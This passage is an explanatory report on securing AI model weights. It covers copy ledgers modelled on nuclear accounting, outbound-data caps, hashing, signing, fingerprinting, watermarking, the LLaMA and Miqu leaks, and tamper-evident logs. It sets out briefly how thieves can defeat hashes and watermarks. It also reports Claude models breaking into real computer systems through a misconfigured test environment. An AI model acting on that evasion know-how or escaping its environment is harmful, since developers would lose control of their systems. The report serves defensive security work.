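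Distillation usually gives an imitator less than theft would. The imitator still has to train a model, and the result may lack abilities that the collected answers didn't cover. In a related attack, model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the answers. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary API access. The experts it consulted had opinions on extracting a whole model that ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. A successful extraction would create a copy outside the organisation without anyone opening the developer's files.

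Signs of either attack are more likely to appear in the records of customers' requests than in an inventory of files. The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) also lists accounts that run around the clock without the pauses of a human user, another indicator from the advisory. A legitimate customer's automated software may also run all night, so constant activity is only a reason to investigate.

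## Balancing a ledger of weight copies

A developer that knows which processes copy its model weights can have them record every copy they make or delete. It can then work out how many copies should exist, much as a nuclear plant works out how much plutonium it should hold:

$$\text{expected copies} = \text{opening copies} + \text{creations} - \text{destructions}$$

Staff search the developer's machines and compare the number of copies they find with the number in the ledger. Copies come in whole numbers, so a difference can't come from imprecise measurement. Either the search went wrong, or a person or program made or deleted a copy without recording it.

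### Areas, custodians and transfers

Nuclear plants divide their sites into material balance areas. A developer could divide its computers into five areas: the training cluster, the evaluation machines, the serving system, the archive, and the space it rents in partners' clouds. The boundary of each area would be a list of machines and storage accounts rather than a wall. Each area would have its own custodian, as in a nuclear plant, and nobody would be in charge of more than one.

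For each copy, the ledger would list an ID number, the model version, the file format, the location, the time and purpose of creation, and the earlier copy it was made from. Software can't duplicate weights without reading them from somewhere, so auditors can tell that an entry is wrong if it lists no source, or a source that no longer existed when the copy was made.

Transfers of weights need more care than transfers of nuclear material. A can that goes to the production line leaves the storeroom, but software moves weights between disks by writing a new copy and then deleting the old one, and the deletion may happen hours later or fail. The ledger therefore needs a creation entry for the receiving area as soon as the new copy exists, and a destruction entry for the sending area only after staff or software have confirmed the deletion. If staff recorded a single "move", a failed deletion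 would leave a copy that the ledger did not list.

Software would have to make most of the ledger entries, because a popular service starts and stops replicas at all hours. An in-memory backup that changes with every training step could have one permanent entry, so that the ledger doesn't fill up with entries for hundreds of thousands of copies that each lasted a few seconds.

Staff could then concentrate on approving direct access to the files and transfers between areas. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, approves direct access. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The procedure resembles the countersignature on a nuclear transfer, but it records only that somebody had permission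 to reach the weights, not whether they made a copy.

Partner clouds are the hardest area to account for, because the developer depends on the partner's records. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists its main models as running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service. Versions for US national security work run in Amazon's classified clouds, where Anthropic does not monitor usage and would presumably also struggle to search for copies. The company requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including audit logs and approval for access. A developer can compare its list of copies sent with the partner's list of copies received, as nuclear shippers and receivers do, but the partner may have made further copies even if the lists agree.

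The inventory in Anthropic's report groups models by use, capability and risk, and does not list individual copies. RAND's list of recommended security controls includes a central inventory of production models. That would be a useful start, but a single production model can have hundreds of copies. The list also includes regular backups of the weights, and each backup is another copy to enter in the ledger.

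### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a developer starts a month with 40 registered copies. During the month its software records 760 creations and 690 destructions, so there should be 40 + 760 − 690 = 110 copies at the end. Staff check every location in the ledger, search the developer's other machines for more copies, and find 112 in total.

The difference of two looks small, but it conceals a larger problem. Only 107 of the copies match entries in the ledger. The other five are unregistered, and three registered copies are missing. There are therefore eight discrepancies to explain:

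| Area | Opening | Created | Destroyed | Expected | Found | Missing | Unregistered | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | 20 | 240 | 236 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 60 | 58 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Serving | 12 | 320 | 282 | 50 | 49 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Archive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner cloud | 4 | 138 | 114 | 28 | 29 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
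| **Total** | **40** | **760** | **690** | **110** | **112** | **3** | **5** | **+2** |

The training cluster has the right number of copies, but one registered checkpoint is missing and one unregistered checkpoint is present. Staff find that the two are identical and that an engineer renamed a directory halfway through the month. The total would also be right if an insider had made a secret copy and deleted an old one to keep the count unchanged. Staff therefore have to match copies one by one, even in an area where the totals agree.

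The two missing replicas were on a serving machine, and a crash erased its memory before the software could record the loss. The remaining four unregistered copies are two files left over from evaluation jobs, an old cache on a serving machine, and an automatic snapshot in the partner's cloud.

Each missing copy turns out to have been destroyed without a record, and each unregistered copy to have been created without one. The renamed checkpoint counts as both a destruction and a creation. The corrected balance is therefore 40 + 765 − 693 = 112. Staff should register the unwanted copies before deleting them, so that a record of them survives. They also need to find out who had access to those copies before they were registered.

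Timing can create false discrepancies. The example has roughly one creation and one destruction an hour, so about 12 changes would occur during a six-hour scan. If staff compared the results with a ledger printed at the start, a new copy would look unregistered if it was created before the scan reached its location, and a deleted copy would look missing if it was deleted before then. On average, this would affect half the changes, adding about six false discrepancies to the eight real ones.

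A nuclear plant avoids this by stopping movements during the count, but a developer can't easily shut down a service that customers are using. The developer could instead record when the scan checks each location and compare each result with the ledger at that time.

### Why theft can leave the count unchanged

A plutonium thief leaves a deficit behind, but someone who copies weights need not. Different events would affect the balance of a developer with 110 registered copies as follows:

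| Event | Expected | Found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder sends the contents of a registered copy abroad | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| An employee saves an extra copy on an internal disk and forgets it | 110 | 111 | +1 |
| An employee saves an extra copy and deletes it before the scan | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| A thief carries off a disk that holds a registered copy | 110 | 109 | −1 |

A fuel plant can't create plutonium, but a developer can make any number of copies of a model's weights. The copy balance counts only recorded creations, so a copy that was made and removed without being recorded doesn't affect the result. When the balance closes, the developer knows that its ledger matches what the scan found that day, but not how many copies existed the day before.

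A developer should worry more about extra copies that the ledger doesn't list than about missing ones, whereas a nuclear accountant worries most about missing material. Most missing copies will probably be deletions that nobody recorded, although staff have to rule out a stolen disk. An unregistered copy is a set of working weights that nobody is responsible for protecting, and it may be a sign that somebody is preparing to steal them.

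The scan will find such a copy only if the copy still exists when the scan runs. A copy that exists for 13 minutes, the time needed to send 1 TB over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, has a 0.9 per cent chance of existing during a daily scan. Scans are therefore much better at finding forgotten files than at catching a quick theft.

### What a scan can find

Suppose a scan covers 95 per cent of the developer's storage and recognises 90 per cent of the copies there. If unregistered copies are spread evenly across the storage, the chance of finding any particular one is

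$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

For a copy on a thief's server, the chance is zero however good the scan is.

In the example, the scan found five unregistered copies. If it finds 85.5 per cent of such copies on average, the estimated true number is about 5 / 0.855 = 5.8, so there may well be a sixth that the scan missed.

Repeating a scan may not find a missing copy. Suppose a scan covers 95 per cent of the storage and recognises 90 per cent of the copies there. If it misses copies at random, perhaps because a file happened to be in use, a second scan raises the recognition rate to 99 per cent and the overall chance of finding a copy to 0.94. More scans cannot raise that chance above 0.95, because they don't cover the other 5 per cent of the storage. If the scanner misses a copy because it doesn't know the file format, it will miss that copy every time, much as a systematic error recurs in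 repeated nuclear measurements.

Unregistered copies probably aren't spread evenly. A scan is likely to leave out old backups, faulty machines and personal workspaces, which are also places where people forget files. If half of the unregistered copies were in the unscanned 5 per cent, the chance of finding a given one would drop to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A developer can raise that chance by allowing weights in fewer places. RAND's control list, for example, includes keeping them on secure servers and off local devices.

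Replicas need a separate check because they are in accelerator memory, where a disk search won't find them. Staff can query the software that manages the machines for a list of loaded models, but the list is only as reliable as that software.

A developer can test its scan by running it without the ledger and counting how many registered copies it finds. With the figures above, the scan would find about 94 of the 110. Staff found 107 in the example because they used the ledger to see where to look. This test probably overstates how well the scan works, since registered copies tend to be in ordinary places and familiar formats. Hiding harmless test files in unusual places would test the scan harder without putting any more real weights at risk.

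### Accounting for outbound data

Nobody can count the copies outside the organisation, but most ways of getting one there involve sending data across its boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle behind limits on such data: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB of anything, whatever the method. The developer can therefore balance data instead of copies:

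$$\text{unexplained data} = \text{all outbound data} - \text{outbound data with a verified purpose}$$

Counters on every outgoing connection supply the first term. The second term consists of replies to customers, logs, software updates, approved transfers and anything else staff can match to a record. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require reading out the full weights, so few legitimate transfers should be as large as a copy of the weights.

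If 10 TB of data leaves each day and staff can explain 99.9 per cent of it, 10 GB a day remains unexplained. That might just be badly labelled logs, but over 100 days it adds up to 1 TB, enough for one 8-bit copy of a model with a trillion parameters.

This is the same problem as the protracted theft of plutonium, in which each week's loss is too small to stand out. But the developer has one advantage, because a network counter can count bytes exactly, while a plant may be unable to measure its plutonium to better than 1 per cent. The unexplained 10 GB comes from poor records rather than the limits of an instrument, so the developer can reduce it by keeping better records.

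How much unexplained data is acceptable depends on the smallest file that would still give a thief a working model. For the trillion-parameter model, the time needed to accumulate a copy would be:

| Form of the model | Size | At 100 GB a day | At 10 GB a day | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 140 days | 1,400 days | 14,000 days |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 20 days | 200 days | 2,000 days |
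| 8-bit weights | 1 TB | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 5 days | 50 days | 500 days |

A developer that based its threshold on the checkpoint would think it had nearly four years when it had 50 days. Even the last row may overstate the time available. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression makes weights easier to steal, so the developer should test how small a usable copy can be.

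Staff also need a running total, because no single day will look alarming. They might investigate whenever the unexplained data adds up to a tenth of the smallest usable copy, or 50 GB in this example. At 10 GB a day, that would happen every five days, and staff would stop taking the alarm seriously. To have no more than one such alarm a year, they would have to cut the unexplained data from 10 GB a day to about 0.14 GB, or 0.0014 per cent of the day's total. Treating 10 GB a day as normal and subtracting it would hide a steady leak, just as correcting for a supposed bias can hide a steady theft of plutonium.

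The total of unexplained data should keep running for as long as the same version of the weights is in use, and perhaps longer if pieces of similar versions would work together. If it were reset each month, it would miss a thief who puts together pieces from different months. The total should also cover all the sites that hold the model. If 20 sites each have 10 GB of unexplained data a day, the combined 200 GB a day would be enough for a 4-bit copy in two and a half days.

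### Capping the total

Counting unexplained data misses any weights wrongly recorded as explained traffic. If a thief disguised weights as ordinary replies, using 1 per cent of the explained traffic, 100 GB a day would leave without appearing in the unexplained total.

Matching individual messages, as staff match individual copies, can make the explanations more reliable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which every message that leaves a serving machine must answer an incoming request. An attacker inside the system could then send data out only in response to requests from someone outside, so the paper also recommends checking users' identities and monitoring their traffic.

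A stricter approach is to cap all outbound data, explained or not. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose this for SL5, the highest of RAND's five levels of protection for weights, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Under their draft standard, systems that need direct access to the weights would be in isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Hardware at the boundary would limit the outbound rate, so the cap would hold even if nobody noticed an attack. The draft lists bandwidth accounting as an additional measure and lets each organisation set its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

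The cap could be very tight. If the developer wanted the theft of a 0.5 TB copy to take at least a year, it could let out only about 1.4 GB a day, or 127 kilobits per second. At roughly four bytes a token, that is about 340 million tokens a day. A team using a model for its own research might manage within that limit, but a popular public service could not. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They acknowledge that their approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

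Developers can get more use out of a small allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, combining results before sending them, and keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* recommends compressing replies, since text generally compresses much better than weights do. A tenfold compression would raise the daily allowance from 340 million tokens to 3.4 billion without giving a thief any more bytes. In the paper's more radical design, a weaker model outside asks the most capable model questions, receives only a few bits at a time in answer, and writes the full reply itself.

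Images, audio and video take up far more space than text, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests keeping the language model physically separate from the machines that assemble them. Only the model's smaller output would then cross the boundary between them, and the developer would have a second place to count data, inside the organisation.

A tight cap prevents ordinary work over the network, such as copying a checkpoint to another site. At 1.4 GB a day, a 14 TB checkpoint would take more than 27 years. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might rule out training a model across several sites. Carrying drives would, however, make the accounting more like a nuclear plant's, because a drive has a serial number and can travel in a sealed case, and the receiver can report that it never arrived.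 The developer would have to track its drives as carefully as its network traffic, because somebody who walked out with an unencrypted one could bypass the cap.

### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced limits on data leaving the secure environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The limits were among more than 100 security controls, most of which followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic described the limits as more unusual and experimental.

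Anthropic called the limits preliminary and published no figures for them. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out before somebody noticed. It had already benefited from setting the limits, because staff had to work out what data was leaving and why. A developer would need the same information to calculate its unexplained data.

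The security standard that Anthropic was implementing did not cover theft by states that specifically target the company or by "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Nuclear accounting is designed largely to catch employees with that kind of access.

By February 2026, Anthropic also had controls to stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. In 2025 it had described the bandwidth limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case these became necessary. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. But in the 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but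 had done less on the physical security such environments would need.

The same update describes a prototype that checks whether the outputs of Anthropic's live service come from a particular set of weights. If such checks proved reliable, they would make it much harder to pass off stolen data as a reply, and the developer could be more confident in the explained part of its traffic. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027. A ledger of copies could draw on these records, although Anthropic has not said it plans to keep one.

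A bandwidth limit also gives staff time to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a security incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning of it. According to the company's risk report, nobody took model weights. In 90 minutes, an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry 6.75 TB, or more than six 8-bit copies of the trillion-parameter model. With a limit of 10 GB a day, less than 1 GB could leave in that time.

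The limits protect only the connections that staff apply them to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because somebody had misconfigured a test environment run by another company. The account concerns break-ins rather than stolen weights, but the same kind of mistake could undermine the accounting of outbound data. If nobody knows a connection exists, nobody will put a counter on it, and the data that leaves through it will not appear in the balance, even as unexplained data.

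## What hashes and fingerprints can identify

A scan can find a copy of a model only if it can identify the model's weights in a file. The simplest way is to compute the file's hash and look for it in the ledger. A hash is a short value that changes, in practice, whenever any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one sentence or 2 TB of weights.

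### File hashes and hash trees

There are far more possible files than 256-bit values, so some files must share a hash. Two files with the same hash are a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find one in practice. Someone trying files at random would need about $2^{128}$ (or $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) attempts to have a good chance of finding a SHA-256 collision. A machine that tried a billion billion files a second would take about ten trillion years.

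Collision resistance, the difficulty of making two files with the same hash, protects the ledger against dishonest employees. Without it, an engineer could give a file of harmless test data the same hash as a file of the real weights, get approval to send out the first, and then send the second. Researchers have produced collisions for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a ledger should not rely on either.

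Large models come in many shards, and a hash tree gives the whole set a single value. Software hashes each shard, joins the results in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains, called the root. For four shards with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

$$H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. Changing any shard changes the root. An auditor who wants to check only the third shard can hash it and recompute the root from two stored values, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$, without reading the other shards. With 1,024 shards, the auditor needs ten stored values, or 320 bytes.

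Each machine can hash its own shards, which helps because reading the data takes most of the time. At 2 GB a second, one machine would take 66 days to hash the 11,414 TB in the earlier census of a hypothetical model, while a hundred machines would take 16 hours.

If a file's hash matches one in the ledger, the file is bit-for-bit identical to the registered one. But a hash identifies a version of the weights rather than a particular copy, so all 500 cached files in that census could have the same hash. Cans of uranium powder, by contrast, have different serial numbers even when their contents are identical. A matching hash also doesn't show who made the copy or how many others exist. If the hash doesn't match, the file may still contain the same model in another form.

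### One model in several forms

Most of the processes that create copies also rewrite the files, which changes their hashes. A developer can allow for some of this by hashing the numbers instead of the files. Software would reassemble the shards into complete matrices, or tensors, give them standard names and a standard order, write every number in the same format, and then hash the result. This normalised hash would survive some changes that the file hash does not:

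| What happens to the original weights | Same file hash? | Same normalised hash? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies or renames the files | Yes | Yes |
| Software reshards them | No | Yes |
| Software converts them to another file format | No | Yes, if it rounds no numbers and the auditor's software can undo any rearrangement |
| Engineers quantise them | No | No |
| Engineers fine-tune them | No | No |
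| Someone encrypts the files | No | Only after decryption |

Quantisation discards digits that nobody can recover from the smaller file. The developer could quantise its own weights with popular tools and register the resulting hashes in advance, but a thief who used a different tool or setting would produce a file whose hash matched none of them.

Fine-tuning sometimes changes only part of a model. If the ledger also holds a separate hash for each weight matrix, the untouched matrices will still match and show where the new model came from. If engineers train a small add-on instead, the original files don't change.

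Encrypted weights look like random data, and encrypting the same file with two different keys gives two different results. A scan might flag a 1 TB file of apparently random data as suspicious, but only someone with the key could tell what it contained.

A thief can also defeat both kinds of hash on purpose by changing the last digit of a single weight. Hashes are therefore useful for checking registered copies and finding forgotten ones, but not for finding disguised ones.

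### Model signing

A developer can prove where a model came from by hashing it and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone who receives the model can then recompute the hash and check the signature. Google (2025) recommends this because people can't inspect a model's weights to see whether an attacker has tampered with them.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool in April that can sign models of any size or format. By June, OpenSSF (2025) was also promoting a specification, with contributors from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The tool can use Sigstore, a service for signing software. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checking a model specifies the expected signer and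 the login provider that vouches for the signer's identity. The package was still labelled an alpha release in October 2025, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a valid signature confirms that the model is exactly what its creators intended. It does not limit or count copies, because the same signature is valid on every identical copy, including a stolen one. It could even help a thief convince a buyer that the weights are genuine. A thief who deletes the signature still has a working model. RAND therefore lists hashes and signatures as ways to detect unauthorised changes, and a central inventory as a separate control.

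### Comparing weights

An investigator trying to recognise an altered model needs a test that tolerates change. If the investigator has the suspect model's weights, the best evidence is how similar they are to the original model's weights, because training starts from random numbers and traces of that starting point remain in the finished weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. Some of a model's matrices have one row for each hidden unit, the small components that make up a layer. The test compares every row in one model with every row in the other and finds the pairing that makes the rows most similar overall. If one model comes from the other, row 1 tends to pair with row 1, row 2 with row 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. Ten rows would all pair in the right order by chance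 only once in about 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of rows.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One model still matched its original after further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the original's training. The test also has a known false-positive rate, provided that its assumptions about training hold. An investigator who requires a result that would arise by chance once in 1,000 comparisons should wrongly link about one unrelated pair in 1,000.

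A thief can defeat this version by reordering the hidden units and their connections to match. The model still gives exactly the same answers, but row 1 of the copy no longer corresponds to row 1 of the original. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that pairs the two models' rows separately for each of two matrices in the same layer. They argue that a thief has to reorder both matrices in the same way to keep the model working, so the two pairings should still agree.

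The second test also separated all the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, although its false-positive rate rests on experiments rather than proof. It still worked when the researchers replaced each of 32 blocks of the model, one at a time, with a block they had trained from scratch. They also checked for false matches between two models trained on the same data from different random starts. The lowest of 16 results was 0.027, which would count as a match under the common 5 per cent threshold. One such result in 16 is about what chance would produce, but an investigator accusing someone of theft should use a much stricter threshold.

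Another approach compares the models' internal activity. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the patterns associated with refusing a request. The researchers tested seven base models and 76 models derived from them, and found that quantised versions stayed closest to the originals. This fingerprint may be a poor choice for stolen weights, because a thief has an obvious reason to retrain the model not to refuse.

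### Comparing behaviour

If a suspect model runs behind an API, the original developer can't examine its weights and has to rely on its answers. Ordinary answers are poor evidence of whether one model was derived from another. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did.

Carefully chosen prompts work better. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make a particular model consistently prefer one token to another. They tested this method on five base models and around 700 further-trained or quantised versions, and report a high detection rate with a near-zero false positive rate. The method also works on models already in circulation, because the developer doesn't have to plant anything in them beforehand.

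Even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches when a developer checks many models. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a search of 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 100. A behavioural match is therefore weak proof on its own, though it is a good reason to seek access to the weights.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret query. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier methods of this kind. One uses eight queries made of random characters and counts a single correct reply as a match. The other uses 1,024 ordinary questions with odd answers, such as "Deutsch" for a question about Germany's official language, and requires a set number of correct replies.

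Planted fingerprints can survive some fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) fine-tuned ten fingerprinted versions of each model it tested, for three passes through the training data. Nearly all the fingerprints survived in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and slightly fewer in a model with half a billion. But with only ten versions of each model, the true survival rate could plausibly be as low as 74 per cent even if all ten fingerprints survived.

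Results from different studies are also hard to compare, because researchers disagree about which models count as related. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a benchmark, LeafBench, of 149 models built from seven originals, including distilled models. Zhu and colleagues instead treat a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. Their definition suits a ledger of copies better, since a distilled model is not a copy.

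### A different watermark in each copy

The methods so far can show that a suspect model came from the developer, but not which copy the thief took. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) proposes putting a different watermark into the weights each customer receives, so that a leaked model can be traced to the customer who leaked it. These watermarks are the closest equivalent to the serial number on a can of uranium.

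One fingerprinting method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Each customer's copy contains a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, different codes. When the developer enters a secret trigger phrase, small changes in the copy's weights make the router choose particular experts, and this choice reveals one symbol of the code. The changes should have little effect on routing for normal prompts.

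The developer trains 64 small add-ons, one for each value of each symbol, and merges into each copy the 16 that match its symbols. Training the add-ons took 1.3 and 2.1 hours for the two models that Liu and colleagues timed, and preparing each new copy took at most 3.2 seconds.

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add a watermark without further training. The developer adjusts numbers at 50 places in the part of the model that represents individual tokens, so that the weights satisfy equations based on a customer's secret key. To identify a copy, the developer tries each customer's key and counts how many of the 50 places match it.

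The two studies report these results when investigators can examine the weights:

| | Liu and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Five, with up to 30 billion parameters | Three, with 2 to 8 billion parameters |
| Unaltered copies | 100% identified, among up to 10,000 customers | 100% detected |
| After 4-bit quantisation | Every code recovered by examining the altered weights | 100% detected for two models, 84% for the smallest |
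| After fine-tuning | At least 98% of symbols readable | 98.8% to 99.96% success, by calculation |

Liu and colleagues could also identify copies from their answers alone. With 128 queries per copy, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 tests. This method produced no false matches, but the only unmarked models they checked were the five base models.

Their fine-tuning test was mild, though, at 300 steps of two examples each. Guo and colleagues used up to 100,000 examples and went through them five times. Both tests were far smaller than the 750 billion tokens of further training in the study by Zhu and colleagues, so a thief with enough computing power might still be able to remove either watermark.

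The false-match rates deserve even more caution, because a false match could lead a developer to accuse an innocent customer. Guo and colleagues put the chance of a false match among 100,000 customers at 0.007 to 0.2 per cent, but they calculated this rather than measuring it. They assume that another customer's key fits each place with a probability of 20 per cent, independently of the others. In their main example, a key has to fit at least 30 of the 50 places to count as a match. The chance that one innocent customer's key does so is

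$$p = \sum_{k=30}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{50-k} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

If p is the chance of a false match for one customer, the chance of at least one among 100,000 customers is $1-(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, or 0.007 per cent. If each place fitted by chance 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, the chance of at least one false match would be about 65 per cent. A developer would need to measure the rate of chance fits on real models before relying on it.

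Watermarks can also make a model slightly worse. Liu and colleagues call the effect negligible, and their watermarked models kept an average of 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy. But one model's score on a coding test fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent, a drop that customers might notice.

Thieves who have several copies can try to obscure the watermarks by averaging the weights. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that many participants train together, describes standard watermarks for tracing leaks as inherently vulnerable to this. Liu and colleagues use codes designed to resist it. If two copies have different values for a symbol, the average contains half of each change, so the developer can look for a pair of customers whose codes would produce that mixture. With 10,000 customers, their standard code could identify every member of groups of up to five. A code with only 12 symbols,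 each with 16 possible values, raised this to 20. Guo and colleagues could detect up to eight customers in one model, but the number varied with the settings.

A developer could use the same method internally by giving each data centre or cloud partner its own marked version. If a stolen copy turned up, the watermark would show which version it came from, and so where to start looking. It would not identify the thief, since an intruder could have taken the copy from an honest partner. It also wouldn't show how many copies exist, because every copy of a marked version carries the same watermark.

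The largest gap in watermarking is that the original model is unmarked. Liu and colleagues assume that it stays secret, but an employee or intruder who reached it could take weights with no watermark. Training checkpoints would normally be unmarked too, since the developer adds the watermark to the finished model.

### How people recognised LLaMA and Miqu

In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice's article *Facebook's powerful large language model leaks online*.

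People could confirm that the files were genuine because the leaker had accidentally included a working download link from Meta. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, used the link to download all 235 GB from Meta's servers. Torrent software checks files by their hashes, and his accepted the download as identical to the leaked files and immediately began sharing it. This was strong evidence that the leaked weights were exactly what Meta had supplied.

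Meta might have identified the leaker from the link, although the matching hashes didn't reveal who it was. In an interview, shawwn said that Meta probably generated a separate link for each approved person and could find the leaker by comparing the leaked link with its list. His explanation is plausible, but he was guessing how Meta's system worked, and Meta has not publicly confirmed that it traced anyone.

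Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker's identifier was in the model itself and that Meta had put it there to catch leakers. Presser's account is more convincing, because he found the link in the torrent and used it. If he is right, the identifier was in one small file that the leaker could have deleted, whereas a watermark would have been in the weights. His download can't show whether the weights also had a watermark, because both sets of files came from the same person's link.

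The second leak was harder to recognise because the public had no official copy to compare it with. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a quantised model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral because it performed well and used Mistral's prompt format. One suggested the name stood for "Mistral quantized". These were reasonable clues, but anyone could have copied the format and chosen the name.

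Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. He said Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later supported that part of his account by comparing weights. The leaked model was clearly related to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, while two other models with the same architecture were not. The test could not link the leak to Mistral because Mistral's own weights were not public.

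Mensch evidently thought he knew which customer was responsible, but he didn't say what he based this on. The watermark may have identified the customer. Mistral could also have found the source by asking, since it had given the model to only a few selected customers. If every customer's copy had the same watermark, the watermark could have shown only that the model was Mistral's.

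## What logs, keys and hardware attestation can record

Hashes and watermarks help staff identify weights they have already found. Staff also need trustworthy records to establish where copies were last month and who made them. But the ledger is a database, so an administrator who took a copy of the weights could later delete the entry for it.

### Making alterations visible

A tamper-evident log can't stop anyone from altering old entries, but it makes the alterations show. In the simplest design, software stores a value $c_i$ with each entry $e_i$, computed from that entry and the value before it:

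$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

$H$ is the hash function and $\|$ again means joining two values end to end. In the earlier example of a month's reconciliation, the software recorded 760 creations and 690 destructions, or 1,450 entries. If an administrator later changes entry 500, the stored hashes for that entry and every later one will no longer match the hashes recomputed from the log.

The administrator could recompute all 951 values in a fraction of a second, and the new chain would look as valid as the old one. So a witness outside the administrator's control has to hold a recent value. If the witness received $c_{1450}$ at the end of the month, they can detect the change because the rewritten chain will end in a different value. A witness who receives a value every day can also tell roughly where the change is, because the values will match until the day of the altered entry and differ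 from then on.

Entries newer than the last value sent to the witness have no protection. The example has about two entries an hour, so sending a value once a day leaves up to 48 of them exposed.

Larger logs use hash trees, like the ones that combine the shards of a model. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, describes a tree that grows from left to right, with the log's operator signing a new root after each addition. An auditor can use a few stored hashes to confirm that an entry is in the log, just as with a single shard. According to *PDFS* (2018), an untrusted operator must be able to prove that every entry is still present and that each version of the log is consistent with all earlier ones. The witness needs only the root to check this, so the developer doesn't have to reveal how many copies it has or where they are.

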